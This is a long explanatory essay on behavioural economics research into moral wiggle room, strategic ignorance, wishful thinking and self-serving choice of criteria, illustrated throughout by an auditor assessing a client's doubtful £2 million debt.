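By June 2024, more than 1,800 papers had used the phrase "moral wiggle room". Some researchers use it for features of a situation, as Dana and colleagues did, and others use it for almost any justification of immoral behaviour. That year, a group of researchers tried to restate the idea as testable propositions and found seven gaps in the original account.

Dana and colleagues defined wiggle room as the loss of a clear link between a dictator's action and its result, but this definition leaves out cases where only the dictator's intention is unclear. In an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber, for example, outsiders punished selfish dictators less if the dictators had not looked at the recipient's payoffs, even though the outsiders could see exactly what the dictators had chosen. The restated theory therefore defines wiggle room as features of a situation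 that obscure whether a person meant to be selfish.

The multiple-dictator treatment doesn't fit this definition. A recipient who gets $1 knows that both dictators saw the payoffs and chose A, so their intentions are clear. Under the restated theory, the extra selfishness comes from diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less answerable for harm they do together. A paper by the economist Reuben cites the 2007 experiment for the same explanation. Excluding the treatment makes most sense if only the recipient's opinion counts. A dictator can still think that the other will probably choose B, which would make choosing A harmless, and that thought may be enough to protect the dictator's self-image.

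The restated theory says that wiggle room works mainly by reducing the damage people expect to their social image, with smaller roles for guilt and for what they think others consider acceptable. It gives self-image little or no role. That is hard to reconcile with the double-blind replication, where nobody could trace a choice to a dictator and yet 78 percent were fair when the payoffs were visible. Vu and colleagues also interpret their results in terms of self-image. The replication is too small to settle the matter, and people may keep habits formed in public even when their choices are anonymous. The difference matters in auditing because a second reader of the file could threaten an auditor's social image but might have little effect on a self-image that the auditor protects in private.

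The restated theory has the advantage that an experiment could prove it wrong. The theory fails if wiggle room makes people more selfish without changing how much damage they expect to their image, how guilty they feel, or what they consider acceptable. It also predicts that wiggle room will most affect people who care a lot about their reputation and only moderately about others, because very generous people will find out how their choices affect others anyway and very selfish people don't need an excuse.

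### When the effect shrinks or disappears

Across 14 of the published studies in the meta-analysis, Grossman and Hua found that the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 percent, with a median of 44 percent. Small differences in experimental design seem to explain some of this range. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, ignorance was most common when it was the default, less common when people had to choose actively, and least common when the default was to reveal the payoffs. Grossman, Hua and two co-authors later found much less ignorance when the decision to look had its own screen than when it shared a screen with the choice between A and B, though Grossman had earlier found almost no difference between the two layouts.

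The preregistered plan *Strategic Ignorance with Third-Party Information Provision* (2023) describes how hard it can be to reproduce the effect. The researchers wanted to study what happens when a bystander can tell dictators what they would rather not know, so they first needed a setting in which dictators avoided the information. A 2019 experiment by Lind, Nyborg and Pauls had not provided one, because 78 percent of its dictators looked even with no bystander present. In the new team's first attempt, run online with 116 pairs, more dictators chose selfishly when the payoffs were hidden, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.148). About half of the recruits had dropped out before the experiment began, which may have distorted the result. In pilot studies, changing the wording or screen design moved the share of dictators who avoided the information from almost none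 to a majority.

The researchers responded by redesigning the experiment to avoid discouraging ignorance. They put both decisions on one screen and drew as little attention as possible to the option of looking. That was reasonable, since a remedy can only be studied where the problem occurs. But if other teams also adjust their designs until enough people avoid the information, the 40 percent average describes settings that favour ignorance and is a poor guide to how often people avoid inconvenient facts elsewhere. The meta-analysis is also limited, Big Think notes, because most participants came from Europe and the United States and each made the decision only once.

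Asking people what they think others do may also reduce ignorance. In exploratory comparisons between separate studies, the ignorance rate was 62 percent without such a question and 32 percent with it. *Belief Elicitation as Behavioral Design* (Hua, 2025) describes a preregistered test that randomly assigns people to answer the question before deciding, after deciding, or not at all. Hua conservatively assumes a drop of 20 percentage points. Hua's earlier work found no evidence that people convince themselves beforehand that ignorance is normal so that they can exploit it.

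Van der Weele, Kulisa, Kosfeld and Friebel (2014) tested whether people would use wiggle room to avoid returning a favour, and Grossman and Hua list the study among those that found no effect. People may find it harder to excuse themselves from an obligation to someone who has already been generous to them than from a general sense that they ought to share with a stranger.

Any obligation an auditor feels is likely to be towards the client, who pays the fee. The investors have done the auditor no favours, and the auditor may never meet them. If the laboratory result carries over to auditing, wiggle room would weaken the auditor's consideration for investors but not the auditor's loyalty to the client.

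### From sharing money to paid judgment

The closest parallel in paid work is a test that nobody runs because the result could be unwelcome. The auditor who doesn't phone the suppliers is like a participant who doesn't press the button. The experiments on defaults suggest that it matters whether a test is routine or done only on request. If the firm phones suppliers on every audit, the auditor would have to cancel the call to avoid the result, which is harder to pass off as an oversight.

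People can also arrange for others to keep them ignorant. Soraperra and colleagues (2023) built a market in which advisers held ethically relevant information and decision makers chose which adviser to use. About a quarter of the decision makers wanted to avoid the information and looked for advisers who would withhold it, so competition between advisers did little to reduce ignorance or increase generosity. A company that shops for an incurious auditor is doing much the same, although the auditor's fee complicates the comparison. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* argues that people also find biased beliefs much easier to maintain when all their peers share them.

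But the dictators had no obligation to look, and nobody had hired them to do so on someone else's behalf. An auditor who skips a required check has broken a rule, whatever the check would have found, and a court may treat deliberate blindness as knowledge. That should make ignorance a weaker excuse in an audit than in the laboratory. However, the information in the game is free, immediate and conclusive, while real checks take time and money and their results are often open to interpretation. A professional therefore has many more innocent-sounding reasons to skip one. The games do not show which of these differences matters more.

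They also measure generosity rather than accuracy. A dictator who doesn't click can still know the odds exactly, and an auditor who doesn't phone the suppliers could in principle give an unbiased estimate from a thin file by allowing for the chance that they would have had bad news. The estimate becomes biased when the auditor, or someone reading the accounts, treats the unmade call as if it had turned up nothing wrong.

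## Uncertain evidence read towards the payoff

Suppose the auditor does phone the late customer's suppliers. Two say that the customer pays them on time, one is still waiting for three months' payments, and the fourth refuses to comment. The auditor has not avoided the evidence, and the criterion is clear, which is whether the customer will have paid the £2 million by 31 December. But the evidence fits both answers, and the auditor would prefer one of them.

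Researchers can recreate the same problem in a laboratory by asking a question to which they know the right answer. They control how hard the answer is to see and what the participant stands to lose if it is unfavorable.

### Patterns that threaten a shock or a loss

In a 2024 paper, Engelmann and colleagues reported five such experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped patch flash on a screen for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether the stripes tilted left or right. They knew beforehand that if the stripes actually tilted in one direction, say left, they had a one in three chance of an electric shock to the wrist within the next eight seconds. The experimenters had adjusted the shock until each person rated its pain between 7 and 9 out of 10.

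The participants' answers had no effect on the shock, only on a cash prize for accuracy, so their best strategy was to report the tilt as faithfully as possible. But when a left tilt is the dangerous one, the wait is easier for someone who believes the patch tilted right. Wishful thinking makes people less accurate when the pattern is dangerous and more accurate when it is safe, so Engelmann and colleagues measured it by the gap between the two accuracy rates. They also kept switching the dangerous direction so that a general habit of seeing left tilts could not produce a gap.

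The next three experiments took place online and replaced the shock with a possible loss from a sum of money participants held at the start.

| Task | People | Threat | What made the evidence harder to read | Accuracy gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One striped patch | 60 | Electric shock | Stripes closer to vertical | 4.1 |
| One striped patch | 221 | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | Stripes closer to vertical | 16.5 |
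| Eight patches in four seconds | 426 | Loss of £1 | Tilts that pointed less clearly to one answer | 4.3 |
| 100 red and blue dots (which colour has more?) | 407 | Loss of £1 | A more even split | 8.5 |

Across the four experiments, people correctly identified 78.1 percent of the safe patterns and 69.8 percent of the dangerous ones. Engelmann and colleagues could not determine why this gap was four times as large in the second experiment as in the first, and they doubt that the size of the gap in these experiments predicts much outside the laboratory. Most people showed some wishful thinking, but some leaned towards the threatening answer. A person's gap in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their gap in the other half.

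Carelessness caused by fear probably doesn't explain why people were less accurate on dangerous patterns than on safe ones. If it did, they should have done better overall when nothing threatened them. But in the dot task, accuracy without any threat was almost identical to the average for safe and dangerous patterns, and in the second experiment it was only 2.7 points higher. A mistaken belief that answering "right" would prevent the loss doesn't fully explain the gap either, because it was still 8.3 points among the 81 percent of participants who correctly said afterwards that their answers had no influence on the losses.

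### Harder patterns and wider gaps

The gap widened with difficulty in all four experiments. In the shock experiment, it was 2.4 points for the easiest tilts, 2.5 for the middle ones and about 8 for the hardest, and only the gap for the hardest tilts was statistically significant. In the second experiment, the gap was about 9 points wider for the harder of the two tilts. In the dot task, it grew by about 1.2 points with each step from a 54–46 split to a 51–49 split. Few studies isolate ambiguity this well, because the same people faced the same threat under the same criterion and only the clarity of the evidence changed.

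The wish for safety may have changed more answers when the pattern was unclear even if people tried no harder to fool themselves. Suppose each person judges the pattern from a noisy visual score, with left tilts on one side of a dividing line and right tilts on the other, and the wish for safety always nudges the score by the same small amount. A clear pattern usually produces a score too far from the line for the nudge to change the answer. An unclear pattern produces more scores close to the line, so the same nudge changes more answers.

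The experimenters set the easiest tilts in the shock experiment for about 80 percent accuracy and the hardest for about 60 percent. A constant nudge of a tenth of a standard deviation would produce a gap of 5.6 points for the easiest tilts and 7.7 for the hardest. The observed gap rose more steeply, which fits the shift formula's prediction that the nudge grows with uncertainty. But 60 people are too few to establish whether the nudge grows or stays constant. Either way, a person with a stake gives more wrong answers in the convenient direction when the evidence is poor.

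### Accuracy bonuses and clearer evidence

Engelmann and colleagues started from a model much like the belief-shift model, but with a prize for accuracy. The gap between a person's beliefs about safe and dangerous patterns is

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here σ is how prone the person is to anxiety, q is the chance of a shock after a dangerous pattern, Z is how bad the shock is, and M is the prize for accuracy. λ is how mentally hard it is to depart from the evidence, and it rises as the evidence becomes clearer. So clearer evidence and a larger prize should narrow the gap, and a worse shock should widen it.

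The average results supported only the prediction about evidence. Raising the accuracy prize from €1 to €20, from £0.10 to £8, or from £0.05 to £10 had no significant effect on the gap. In the second experiment, the gap was 16.6 points with the small prize and 17.0 with the large one. Participants had noticed the larger prize, since they took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder. Raising the threatened loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

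In the first three experiments, extra effort could do little to help, because the patch flashed for only 150 milliseconds and people couldn't look at it again. In the dot task, people had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. The 9 percent who said they always counted took 14.4 seconds on average and were right 88 percent of the time, and their gap was small and not statistically significant. The 53 percent who never counted took 3.1 seconds and were right 73 percent of the time. A larger prize did not narrow their gap, but it did narrow the gap among the 38 percent who sometimes counted.

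This is the basis for the claim that paying people for accuracy works only where effort can make the evidence clearer. The claim is plausible but has weaker support than the main result. In the dot task, the prize significantly narrowed the gap only in a subgroup, not among all participants. People also chose whether to count, and those who did may be harder to fool for other reasons. The comparison of easy and hard patterns makes the claim somewhat more credible, because the experimenters controlled how clear those patterns were.

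Engelmann and colleagues proposed a second model to fit these results. In it, self-deception has no downside up to a point set by the clarity of the evidence, and is impossible beyond that point. The size of the payoff hardly matters, as in Ridout's justification model, but here people change what they believe, not just the reasons they give. The results do not rule out a modest effect of larger losses, but a fiftyfold increase should have had a much larger effect if people were weighing the benefits of self-deception against its downsides, as the first model assumes.

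Earlier experiments on paying people for accuracy mostly agree. Engelmann and colleagues cite one in which prizes of up to $50 did not correct football fans' excessive hopes for their team, though another found that incentives reduced bias in what people remembered. A bonus for accurate estimates could help the auditor if it prompted a fifth phone call, but would probably do little if the auditor just spent another hour thinking about the same four replies.

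### Losses, gains and fees

The fifth experiment changed only the description of the money. Half of its 600 participants started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever a loss pattern appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained £0.50 whenever a gain pattern appeared. Over 32 trials, both groups had the same possible outcomes and could expect to end up with £8.

The people facing losses were about 14 points better at recognising patterns when the correct answer was the comfortable one. The people hoping for gains were about 5 points better at recognising the patterns that paid them nothing than the ones that paid. They were less anxious and more excited than the first group, so excitement about money does not seem to distort perception as dread does.

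Evidence of wishful thinking is similarly weak in other experiments with gains. Mayraz found it in 2011, but a later team that tried to replicate the result found pessimism instead. Coutts found wishful thinking in one of three tasks, and Barron found no tendency to give good news about prize money more weight than bad.

This weakens any claim that money automatically distorts how people read evidence. An adviser who hopes for a bonus may resemble the participants hoping for gains, while an auditor who fears losing a client of twenty years is closer to those watching their £16 shrink, even if both stand to make the same amount. However, none of the participants were advisers or auditors, and the comparison assumes that professionals think of their fees as gains or losses.

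A more basic difference is that the participants' money in the pattern tasks depended on the truth, which their answers could not alter, while an auditor's fee depends on what the auditor says. A client who is happy with a generous estimate will renew the contract whether or not the late customer pays. The auditor therefore has a reason to report the generous figure even if believing it brings no comfort.

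The article *ambiguous situations make it easier to justify ethical transgressions*, on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes an experiment by Pittarello, Leib and colleagues that comes closer to the auditor's situation. Participants looked at six dice on a screen while a device tracked their gaze. They had to report the number on the die closest to a mark that had just disappeared, and they earned more for higher numbers. When the second-closest die showed a higher number, people looked at it more, and their mistakes tended to go in the profitable direction. Pay that depends on the answer can therefore bias the answer. The researchers call these answers lies, but someone who looked mainly at the wrong die may have believed it was the right one.

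### Good news about other people

If comfort is enough to distort belief, people should also be too quick to trust cheerful news about the world. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler (2022) tested this with more than 1,500 people. Participants estimated, among other things, what percentage of children with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, survive for at least five years. They gave a figure they thought was as likely to be too high as too low, then read a message saying that the true answer was higher, or one saying that it was lower. The message was equally likely to come from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and participants estimated the chance that it came from the accurate source.

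An unbiased person learns nothing about the source from such a message, because they already thought "higher" and "lower" were equally likely, so they should give the same estimate in both cases. Someone who wants more children to survive might trust "higher" more than "lower", and the difference would measure their bias.

Across the topics, which also included infant mortality and global poverty, participants rated good news 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7, so a bias towards good news of much more than 1 point is unlikely. Thaler did detect other biases with the same method. Participants rated news 5.3 points more likely to be true when it suited their political party, and 8.5 points more likely when it said that they had performed better than they expected. He also found no sign that optimists and pessimists were cancelling each other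 out in the average.

In a separate survey, most people expected all three kinds of news to make others happier. Thaler concludes that happiness is not enough, and that people distort their beliefs when doing so serves their self-image, helps them persuade others or affects what they do. This counts against models in which people distort their beliefs somewhat whenever it makes them happier. The finding is less relevant to auditors, who have a personal stake in their contracts that they don't have in a stranger's illness. But it suggests that an auditor whose only stake was feeling pleased for the late-paying customer might estimate the debt quite fairly.

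### Precise feedback and self-regard

People's views of their own ability were the most biased in Thaler's experiment, and four earlier experiments tested whether such a bias depends on imprecision. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer asked people to track dots as quickly as they could. They told some participants that going fast signaled above-average intelligence and others that it signaled below-average intelligence.

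Speed can be a sign of intelligence only if people do not adjust it to get the result they want. Holding a match under a thermometer raises the reading but does not warm the room. Likewise, someone who hurries because they believe speed shows intelligence learns nothing about how intelligent they are. To be reassured by their speed, they have to overlook the extra effort and treat the result as something they only observed.

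Sloman and colleagues gave people feedback on their performance in either vague terms or precise values, and found self-deception only when the feedback was vague. The amount of information in the feedback made no difference, so the vague wording itself seems to have made self-deception possible. An auditor can do something similar by pressing a client's managers for reasons to be optimistic and then treating the number of reasons as evidence. However, the feedback experiments offered people a flattering view of themselves and did not pay them for reaching it.

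### Unknown odds and known odds

Economists call a bet ambiguous when its odds are unknown. A bet on drawing red from a bag of ten red and ten blue balls is only risky, because the odds are known. If the bag instead holds twenty red and blue balls in an unknown mixture, the same bet is ambiguous. Most people prefer the first bag, even though they have no reason to expect better or worse than even odds from the second.

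Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, found that people's usual dislike of ambiguity can reverse when it stands in the way of a selfish choice. Dictators chose between a fairly equal split and an unfair one, which gave the recipient less and made the recipient's payment depend on a lottery with a 50 percent chance of winning. Some dictators knew the odds and others were given ambiguous odds, but the actual distribution of outcomes was the same. Dictators chose the unfair split more often when the odds were ambiguous.

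Dictators also overestimated what the recipient would get on average from the ambiguous lottery. According to an earlier version of the study, *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness*, they did this even when they could earn money for accurate estimates. The extra unfairness disappeared when dictators were held to the dislike of ambiguity they had shown before they had any reason to see it favorably. This result tests the mechanism and also has a practical use. An auditor who had to write down how to treat silent suppliers before phoning any of them would have less freedom to interpret the fourth supplier's silence afterwards.

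People can also use known odds as an excuse to favor themselves. Christine Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, compared how people respond to risk when their own money is at stake and when it is not. She first found the sum for a charity that each participant valued as much as $10 for themselves. Suppose that sum is $20 for one person, who values an even chance of $20 for the charity as much as a certain $9 for the charity. This person values the gamble at 45 percent of its prize, so to be consistent they should value it as much as $4.50 for themselves. Someone who wants an excuse to keep the money will choose less than $4.50 for themselves instead of the gamble, and will justify this by pointing out that the charity might get nothing.

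Exley found that people treated risk to the charity much like risk to themselves when they did not have to choose between money for the charity and money for themselves. When they had to choose, they became more averse to the charity's risk and less averse to their own, and both changes led them to keep more money. A general dislike of risk cannot explain this, because it would make people more averse to both risks.

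The method depends on getting the first step right. Suppose a person needs $25 for the charity to match $10 for themselves, but the experiment records $20. Suppose also that they value an even chance of a prize at 45 percent of the prize, whoever receives it. An even chance of $20 for the charity is then worth $3.60 to them. An even chance of $10 for themselves is worth $4.50, which they value as much as $11.25 for the charity, or 56 percent of the recorded $20. The person appears to be making excuses but treats both risks the same way. Such an error is likely for anyone who would not trade the $10 for even the largest donation on offer. Researchers can detect it with gambles that are almost certain to pay. People have little excuse when the charity is almost certain to get its money, so any large discount that remains must come from an error in the first step.

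Garcia, Massoni and Villeval, in *Ambiguity and excuse-driven behavior in charitable giving*, also found that people use uncertainty as an excuse not to give. But people did so about as often when the odds were known as when they were unknown, which conflicts with Haisley and Weber's result. A bachelor's thesis by Muharam also notes this lack of consensus. Unknown odds can serve as an excuse, but whether they serve better than known odds may depend on the choice people face.

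### When uncertainty makes people more generous

In a 2018 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Kappes and colleagues argue that these experiments cover only one kind of uncertainty. Someone with a bad cold who is deciding whether to go to work does not know whether a colleague will catch it, which Kappes and colleagues call outcome uncertainty. The person may also not know how badly the illness would affect a colleague who did catch it, which they call impact uncertainty.

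As in the earlier results, people behaved less considerately under outcome uncertainty. But they became more considerate under impact uncertainty, when they did not know how much harm a bad outcome would do to the other person. This happened both in decisions about real money and in hypothetical decisions about spreading an infection. Their views of what others would consider acceptable changed in the same direction.

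So uncertainty does not always work as an excuse, and a vague description of the possible victims need not favour the person with the stake. An auditor who is unsure whether investors will lose anything may find it easy to approve a generous estimate, but may become more careful on wondering whether some of them are pensioners who could not afford the loss. The auditor example is an extrapolation, since the decisions studied measured consideration for others, not the accuracy of an estimate.

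### When paid answers misstate beliefs

All of this research relies on inferring beliefs from what people say or choose. Experimenters usually pay for accuracy so that participants do best by reporting their true beliefs. This works only if an extra pound is worth the same to participants whichever answer turns out to be true, which is doubtful when they have a stake in the answer.

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed. She privately thinks he has a 10 percent chance of recovering within a year. Money would mean more to her if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together. If it would mean twice as much, she would pay up to about 18p for a ticket that pays £1 if he recovers. An observer would conclude that she put his chances at 18 percent and take her for a wishful thinker, though her belief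 was still 10 percent.

The same problem may explain the reversed result for gains in the fifth pattern experiment. A participant who reports a no-gain pattern wins the accuracy prize exactly when they miss the gain, so the answer works as a small insurance policy. Engelmann and colleagues found that the reversal became small and statistically insignificant among people who described themselves as risk-seeking, who would have little interest in insurance. In the loss experiments, hedging would have led people to report the loss pattern, but they did the opposite. Hedging therefore cannot have created the gap there and may have made it look smaller than it was.

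Tsakas proposes asking people about something they have no stake in. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial and has an even chance of receiving the drug or a placebo. The researcher asks his wife how likely it is that he was taking the placebo if he recovers, and how likely it is if he doesn't. Once his health is settled, she has no reason to care which pill he took, so paying her for accuracy should work normally.

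Her answers are enough to work out her belief. If she thinks he has a 10 percent chance of recovery on the placebo and 30 percent on the drug, she should answer 25 percent to the first question and about 56 percent to the second. Weighted by the chances that he does and doesn't recover, these answers must average to 50 percent, the overall chance that he got the placebo. That requires a 20 percent chance of recovery. A quarter of recoveries would be on the placebo, or 5 percent of all cases. Since half of all cases involve the placebo, the chance of recovery on it is 10 percent, which matches her original belief.

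A researcher could adapt this to the auditor by supplying a credit report that says the customer will pay but has a 50% chance of being worthless. The auditor would then estimate the probability that the report is worthless, first supposing that the customer pays and then supposing that the customer defaults. The calculation assumes that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, though Tsakas describes how to use additional data to correct for departures from it. It also assumes that the auditor does not care about looking consistent with an estimate they have already given the client.

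## Vague criteria and the choice of a convenient one

Suppose the late-paying customer renegotiated its £2 million debt in the spring. It has missed every payment due under the original contract but made every payment due under the new one. The auditor and the client's managers agree on these facts. The accounts must classify the debt as "performing" or not, but the rulebook does not specify which contract counts. The debt is performing under the new contract but not under the original.

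The auditor can now please the client without getting any facts wrong. Any bias is in the choice of criterion, so a reviewer who checked the payment records would find nothing wrong with them.

### Elastic justification

*Elastic Justification* (Hsee, 1996) distinguished the factors people think they should consider from those they want to consider but know they shouldn't. Suppose a judge at a vegetable show has a friend among the competitors. If the prize goes to the heaviest marrow, the judge reads the scales and the friendship makes no difference. If it goes to the finest marrow, the judge has to decide how much shape, colour and size matter, and may come to believe colour matters most because the friend's marrow has a beautiful colour.

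Hsee proposed that an illegitimate factor has more influence on a judgment when the legitimate factors are ambiguous, a property he called elasticity. Two studies in different settings supported this and suggested that people were justifying the judgment to themselves, not only to an audience. For example, a judge at a show who picks a friend's entry can credit its colour and never has to think "I chose my friend".

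In 2002, Maurice Schweitzer and Hsee applied the idea to people reporting uncertain figures. Imagine two people selling similar used cars with broken odometers. One knows from service records that the car has done between 58,000 and 62,000 miles, while the other knows only that it has done between 40,000 and 80,000. Each would gain the same amount and run the same risk of exposure by telling a buyer "45,000". If they cared only about money and risk, they would be equally likely to say it.

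Across four experiments, Schweitzer and Hsee found that the figures people reported depended on how vague, or "elastic", their private information was, even when the costs and benefits of misreporting stayed the same. Vagueness usually makes a slanted figure both harder to detect and easier to justify to oneself. Because the experiments held the costs constant, a lower risk of being caught can't explain the result.

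Schweitzer and Hsee also found that people's sense of what was justifiable explained the link between elasticity and misreporting. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, since people who have just exaggerated have a motive to call the exaggeration justifiable.

The person with the financial stake can sometimes create the vagueness too. An adviser who thinks the chance of repayment is 55 percent, but wants an investor to think it is 70, can call repayment "probable". The word fits both numbers, so the adviser avoids stating a false one.

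### Fairness principles that pay

Rodriguez-Lara and Moreno-Garrido (2012) studied how people choose between criteria when all the facts are known. As Ridout describes the experiment, participants took a multiple-choice test and earned a "wage" for each correct answer. The wage was set at random and could differ between participants. The experimenters then paired participants and asked one member of each pair to divide the pair's total earnings.

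The pair could apply at least three principles. They could split the money equally, each keep what they had earned, or divide it in proportion to their correct answers, which corrects for the luck of the wage. The table shows what each person would get under each principle, using made-up wages of $0.10 and $0.20 and scores of 20 and 30 correct answers.

| Person dividing the money | Partner | Equal split | By earnings | By correct answers |
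|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wage, 20 correct | High wage, 30 correct | **$4.00** | $2.00 | $3.20 |
| High wage, 30 correct | Low wage, 20 correct | $4.00 | **$6.00** | $4.80 |
| Low wage, 30 correct | High wage, 20 correct | $3.50 | $3.00 | **$4.20** |

The figures in bold show the most profitable principle for each person, and they match what Rodriguez-Lara and Moreno-Garrido found. People with low wages and low scores tended to favour equality, those with high wages and high scores favoured division by earnings, and those with low wages but high scores favoured division by correct answers.

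Chance alone decided who got a high wage and who got a low one, so high scorers in the two wage groups should have had much the same views about fairness. They ended up favouring different principles, and each group favoured the one that paid it more. People who do well on tests may have sincerely believed in rewarding merit before they arrived, which could explain some of the difference between high and low scorers, but it can't easily explain the difference between high scorers on different wages.

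The principles still seem to have limited what people took. Someone who did not care about fairness would have had no reason to follow any of the three.

### Hiring criteria that follow the candidate

In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) found the same flexibility in judgments about job and college applicants. In one experiment, participants chose between a man and a woman for a traditionally male job. For some, the man had more education and the woman had more experience. The others saw these qualifications swapped.

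Participants tended to prefer the man whether he was the better educated or the more experienced candidate. They denied that gender had influenced them and said that whichever qualification he had more of mattered most. Each answer is sensible on its own, so the bias is visible only when the two groups are compared.

Norton and colleagues ran six studies on race and gender, in which people sometimes favoured their own group and sometimes an out-group. They argue that inflating the value of the preferred candidate's strengths lets people appear unbiased to themselves and to others.

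This makes it hard to identify the biased individuals. *The Judgment Bias Task* (Axt, 2018) gives another of their experiments, in which participants chose between two fictional college applicants, as an example of a design that compares groups and so can't show which participants are more biased than others. The hiring experiment has the same limitation. Some of the people who chose the better-educated man really did think education mattered most, and would have chosen an equally well-educated woman. Similarly, an audit firm can't tell from one generous set of accounts whether the partner who signed it was biased. It would need to see many of the partner's decisions, preferably including some where the same criterion hurt the client.

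The motives inferred from this pattern also depend on the theory used to interpret it. *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023), which develops the justification model, returns to the choice between watching a film alone and watching one beside a disabled stranger. Avoiding the stranger only when the films differ looks like prejudice, but under an earlier and looser model of excuses, someone who prefers to sit with the stranger when all else is equal could make the same choices. Concluding that people wanted to avoid the stranger therefore requires some restriction on what counts as an excuse.

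The hiring experiments show how people adjust their criteria to fit an answer they like. No participant earned more by choosing the man, so applying the finding to financial interest assumes that people would do the same for money.

### Settling the criterion beforehand

If the bias lies in the choice of criterion, it should disappear when people have to choose the criterion before they know whom it favours. Uhlmann and Cohen tested this in *Constructed Criteria*, using three studies in which participants assessed men and women for jobs stereotypically associated with one gender. Participants changed their view of what the job required to suit whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred gender had, rather than seeing the male and female applicants as having different strengths.

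When participants had to commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared. This suggests that the shifting criteria had caused the discrimination. If people had decided on the man first and then made up a reason, fixing the criteria in advance would have changed their explanations but not necessarily their choices.

The experiments in *Mis-Nudging Morality* give reason to doubt that people should always state their standards in advance. Eighty-two students listened to an unpleasant noise and counted the bell rings in it, first for 67 seconds at a fixed wage of $0.25, then for 285 seconds without knowing what they would earn. Afterwards, each went alone into an office with a bowl containing $10 in quarters and a note asking them to take what they believed they should be paid for the longer task, plus the $0.25 for the shorter one.

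Half of the experiment tested a safeguard. Before going into the office, some students wrote down how much they thought they should be paid. When the researchers described this procedure to 40 MBA students, 37 predicted it would do more to stop people taking too much than sending them straight to the bowl. In a larger online sample, 75 percent agreed.

They were wrong. Students who went straight to the bowl took $1.03 on average, close to the $1.06 that 285 seconds of listening would earn at the rate for the short task. Students who had first written down a fair wage took $2.35. The medians were closer, at $0.75 and $1.25, because a few people took a lot, but the difference was still statistically significant. Later experiments in the same paper, one large and preregistered, also found that stating a fair wage led people to take more.

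The students had written down an average of $3.65, even more than they took. Asked an abstract question about fair pay, they apparently named a generous figure and then felt free to take more than they otherwise would have. *Mis-Nudging Morality* attributes this to the question being hypothetical, and asking it more realistically reduced the effect.

These results need not contradict the hiring studies. The employers in *Constructed Criteria* set their standard without knowing which applicant it would help, whereas the students knew whom a high wage would help. An advance commitment seems more likely to work when people make it before they can tell which answer is convenient. Haisley and Weber, for example, held dictators to the dislike of ambiguity that the dictators had shown earlier. An auditor who defines "performing" after reading the late customer's file has lost most of that protection.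 But the two experiments differ in many other ways, and neither tested this explanation directly.

### A commission and three pairs of investments

In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) varied both when the temptation came and how good the excuse was. Participants acted as advisers, recommending one of two investments to a client, and earned a $1 commission if they recommended a particular one. Unlike the people watching striped patterns, who earned the same whatever they hoped to see, these advisers were paid for giving a certain answer, which makes their position closer to that of an auditor who wants to keep a client.

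Some advisers learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments. Others evaluated the investments privately first, then learned which recommendation earned the commission. By the time they gave their advice, both groups had the same information and the same dollar at stake. Advisers who simply weighed the dollar against the client's interests would have given the same advice whether they learned about the commission before or after their evaluation.

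If people need to believe in their advice, it matters whether they learn which investment they are paid to recommend before or after they evaluate the options. Those who know beforehand can look for that investment's good points while forming a view, but those who have already decided that the other investment is better must overrule their own judgment to earn the dollar. Because the evaluation was private, nobody else would know that they had done so. Any reluctance must therefore come largely from self-image, which counts against the view that wiggle room works almost entirely through concern about what other people think.

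Gneezy and colleagues used three pairs of investments. Each pair left the advisers with less of an excuse than the one before. The payoffs below are invented to show the structure, and a coin toss always decides which payoff the client gets.

- **A trade-off between risk and return.** The paid option gives the client $4 or $6, and the alternative gives $2 or $10. The alternative pays more on average, but an adviser can reasonably say that a cautious client would prefer the safer one.
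- **An alternative that is never worse.** The paid option still gives $4 or $6, and the alternative now gives $4 or $10. Caution is no longer a reason to choose the paid option. The adviser can say only that the client might end up with $4 anyway.
- **An alternative that is plainly better.** The paid option gives $4 or $6, and the alternative gives $8 or $10. Nothing respectable can be said for the paid option.

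The table shows how many advisers recommended the option that paid them.

| Alternative to the paid option | Learned of the commission first | Evaluated the investments first |
|---|---|---|
| Different balance of risk and return | Over 60% | 33% |
| Never worse | 53% | 25% |
| Plainly better | About 30% | About 30% |

When advisers could use a trade-off between the options as an excuse, learning about the commission first almost doubled the share who recommended the option that paid it. The effect hardly changed when the alternative was never worse, although advisers then had very little excuse. It disappeared when the alternative was plainly better.

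Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested 139 auditors on five ambiguous cases but included no clear-cut case for comparison. This experiment provides one, the choice in which one investment was plainly better, though its advisers were not professionals and the fee was only a dollar.

Ridout describes a similar result from an experiment in which participants had to choose the funniest of several jokes. Humour is at least as open to interpretation as a client's taste for risk. Each joke's writer could offer to pay participants if that joke won, and the offers influenced the choice only when participants saw them before reading the jokes.

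### The unpaid benchmark and the remaining 30 percent

A recommendation of the paid option isn't necessarily biased. Some advisers would recommend the safer of two investments without a commission, because they are cautious or expect the client to be. So we can't assume that the commission swayed all of the 33 percent who recommended the paid option after evaluating a trade-off. Testing for bias requires a control group of advisers who earn no commission. If a third of the control group recommends the same investment, the commission had no effect on the advisers who learned about it late, but if only a fifth does, it swayed about one in eight of them.

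The comparison between early and late learning doesn't depend on this benchmark. Risk preferences should be about the same in both groups, so they can't explain a gap of almost 30 points.

When one option is plainly better, honest advisers have no reason to recommend the other, even if doing so earns them a dollar. An unpaid control group should almost never recommend it, but about 30 percent of paid advisers did, whether they learned about the dollar early or late.

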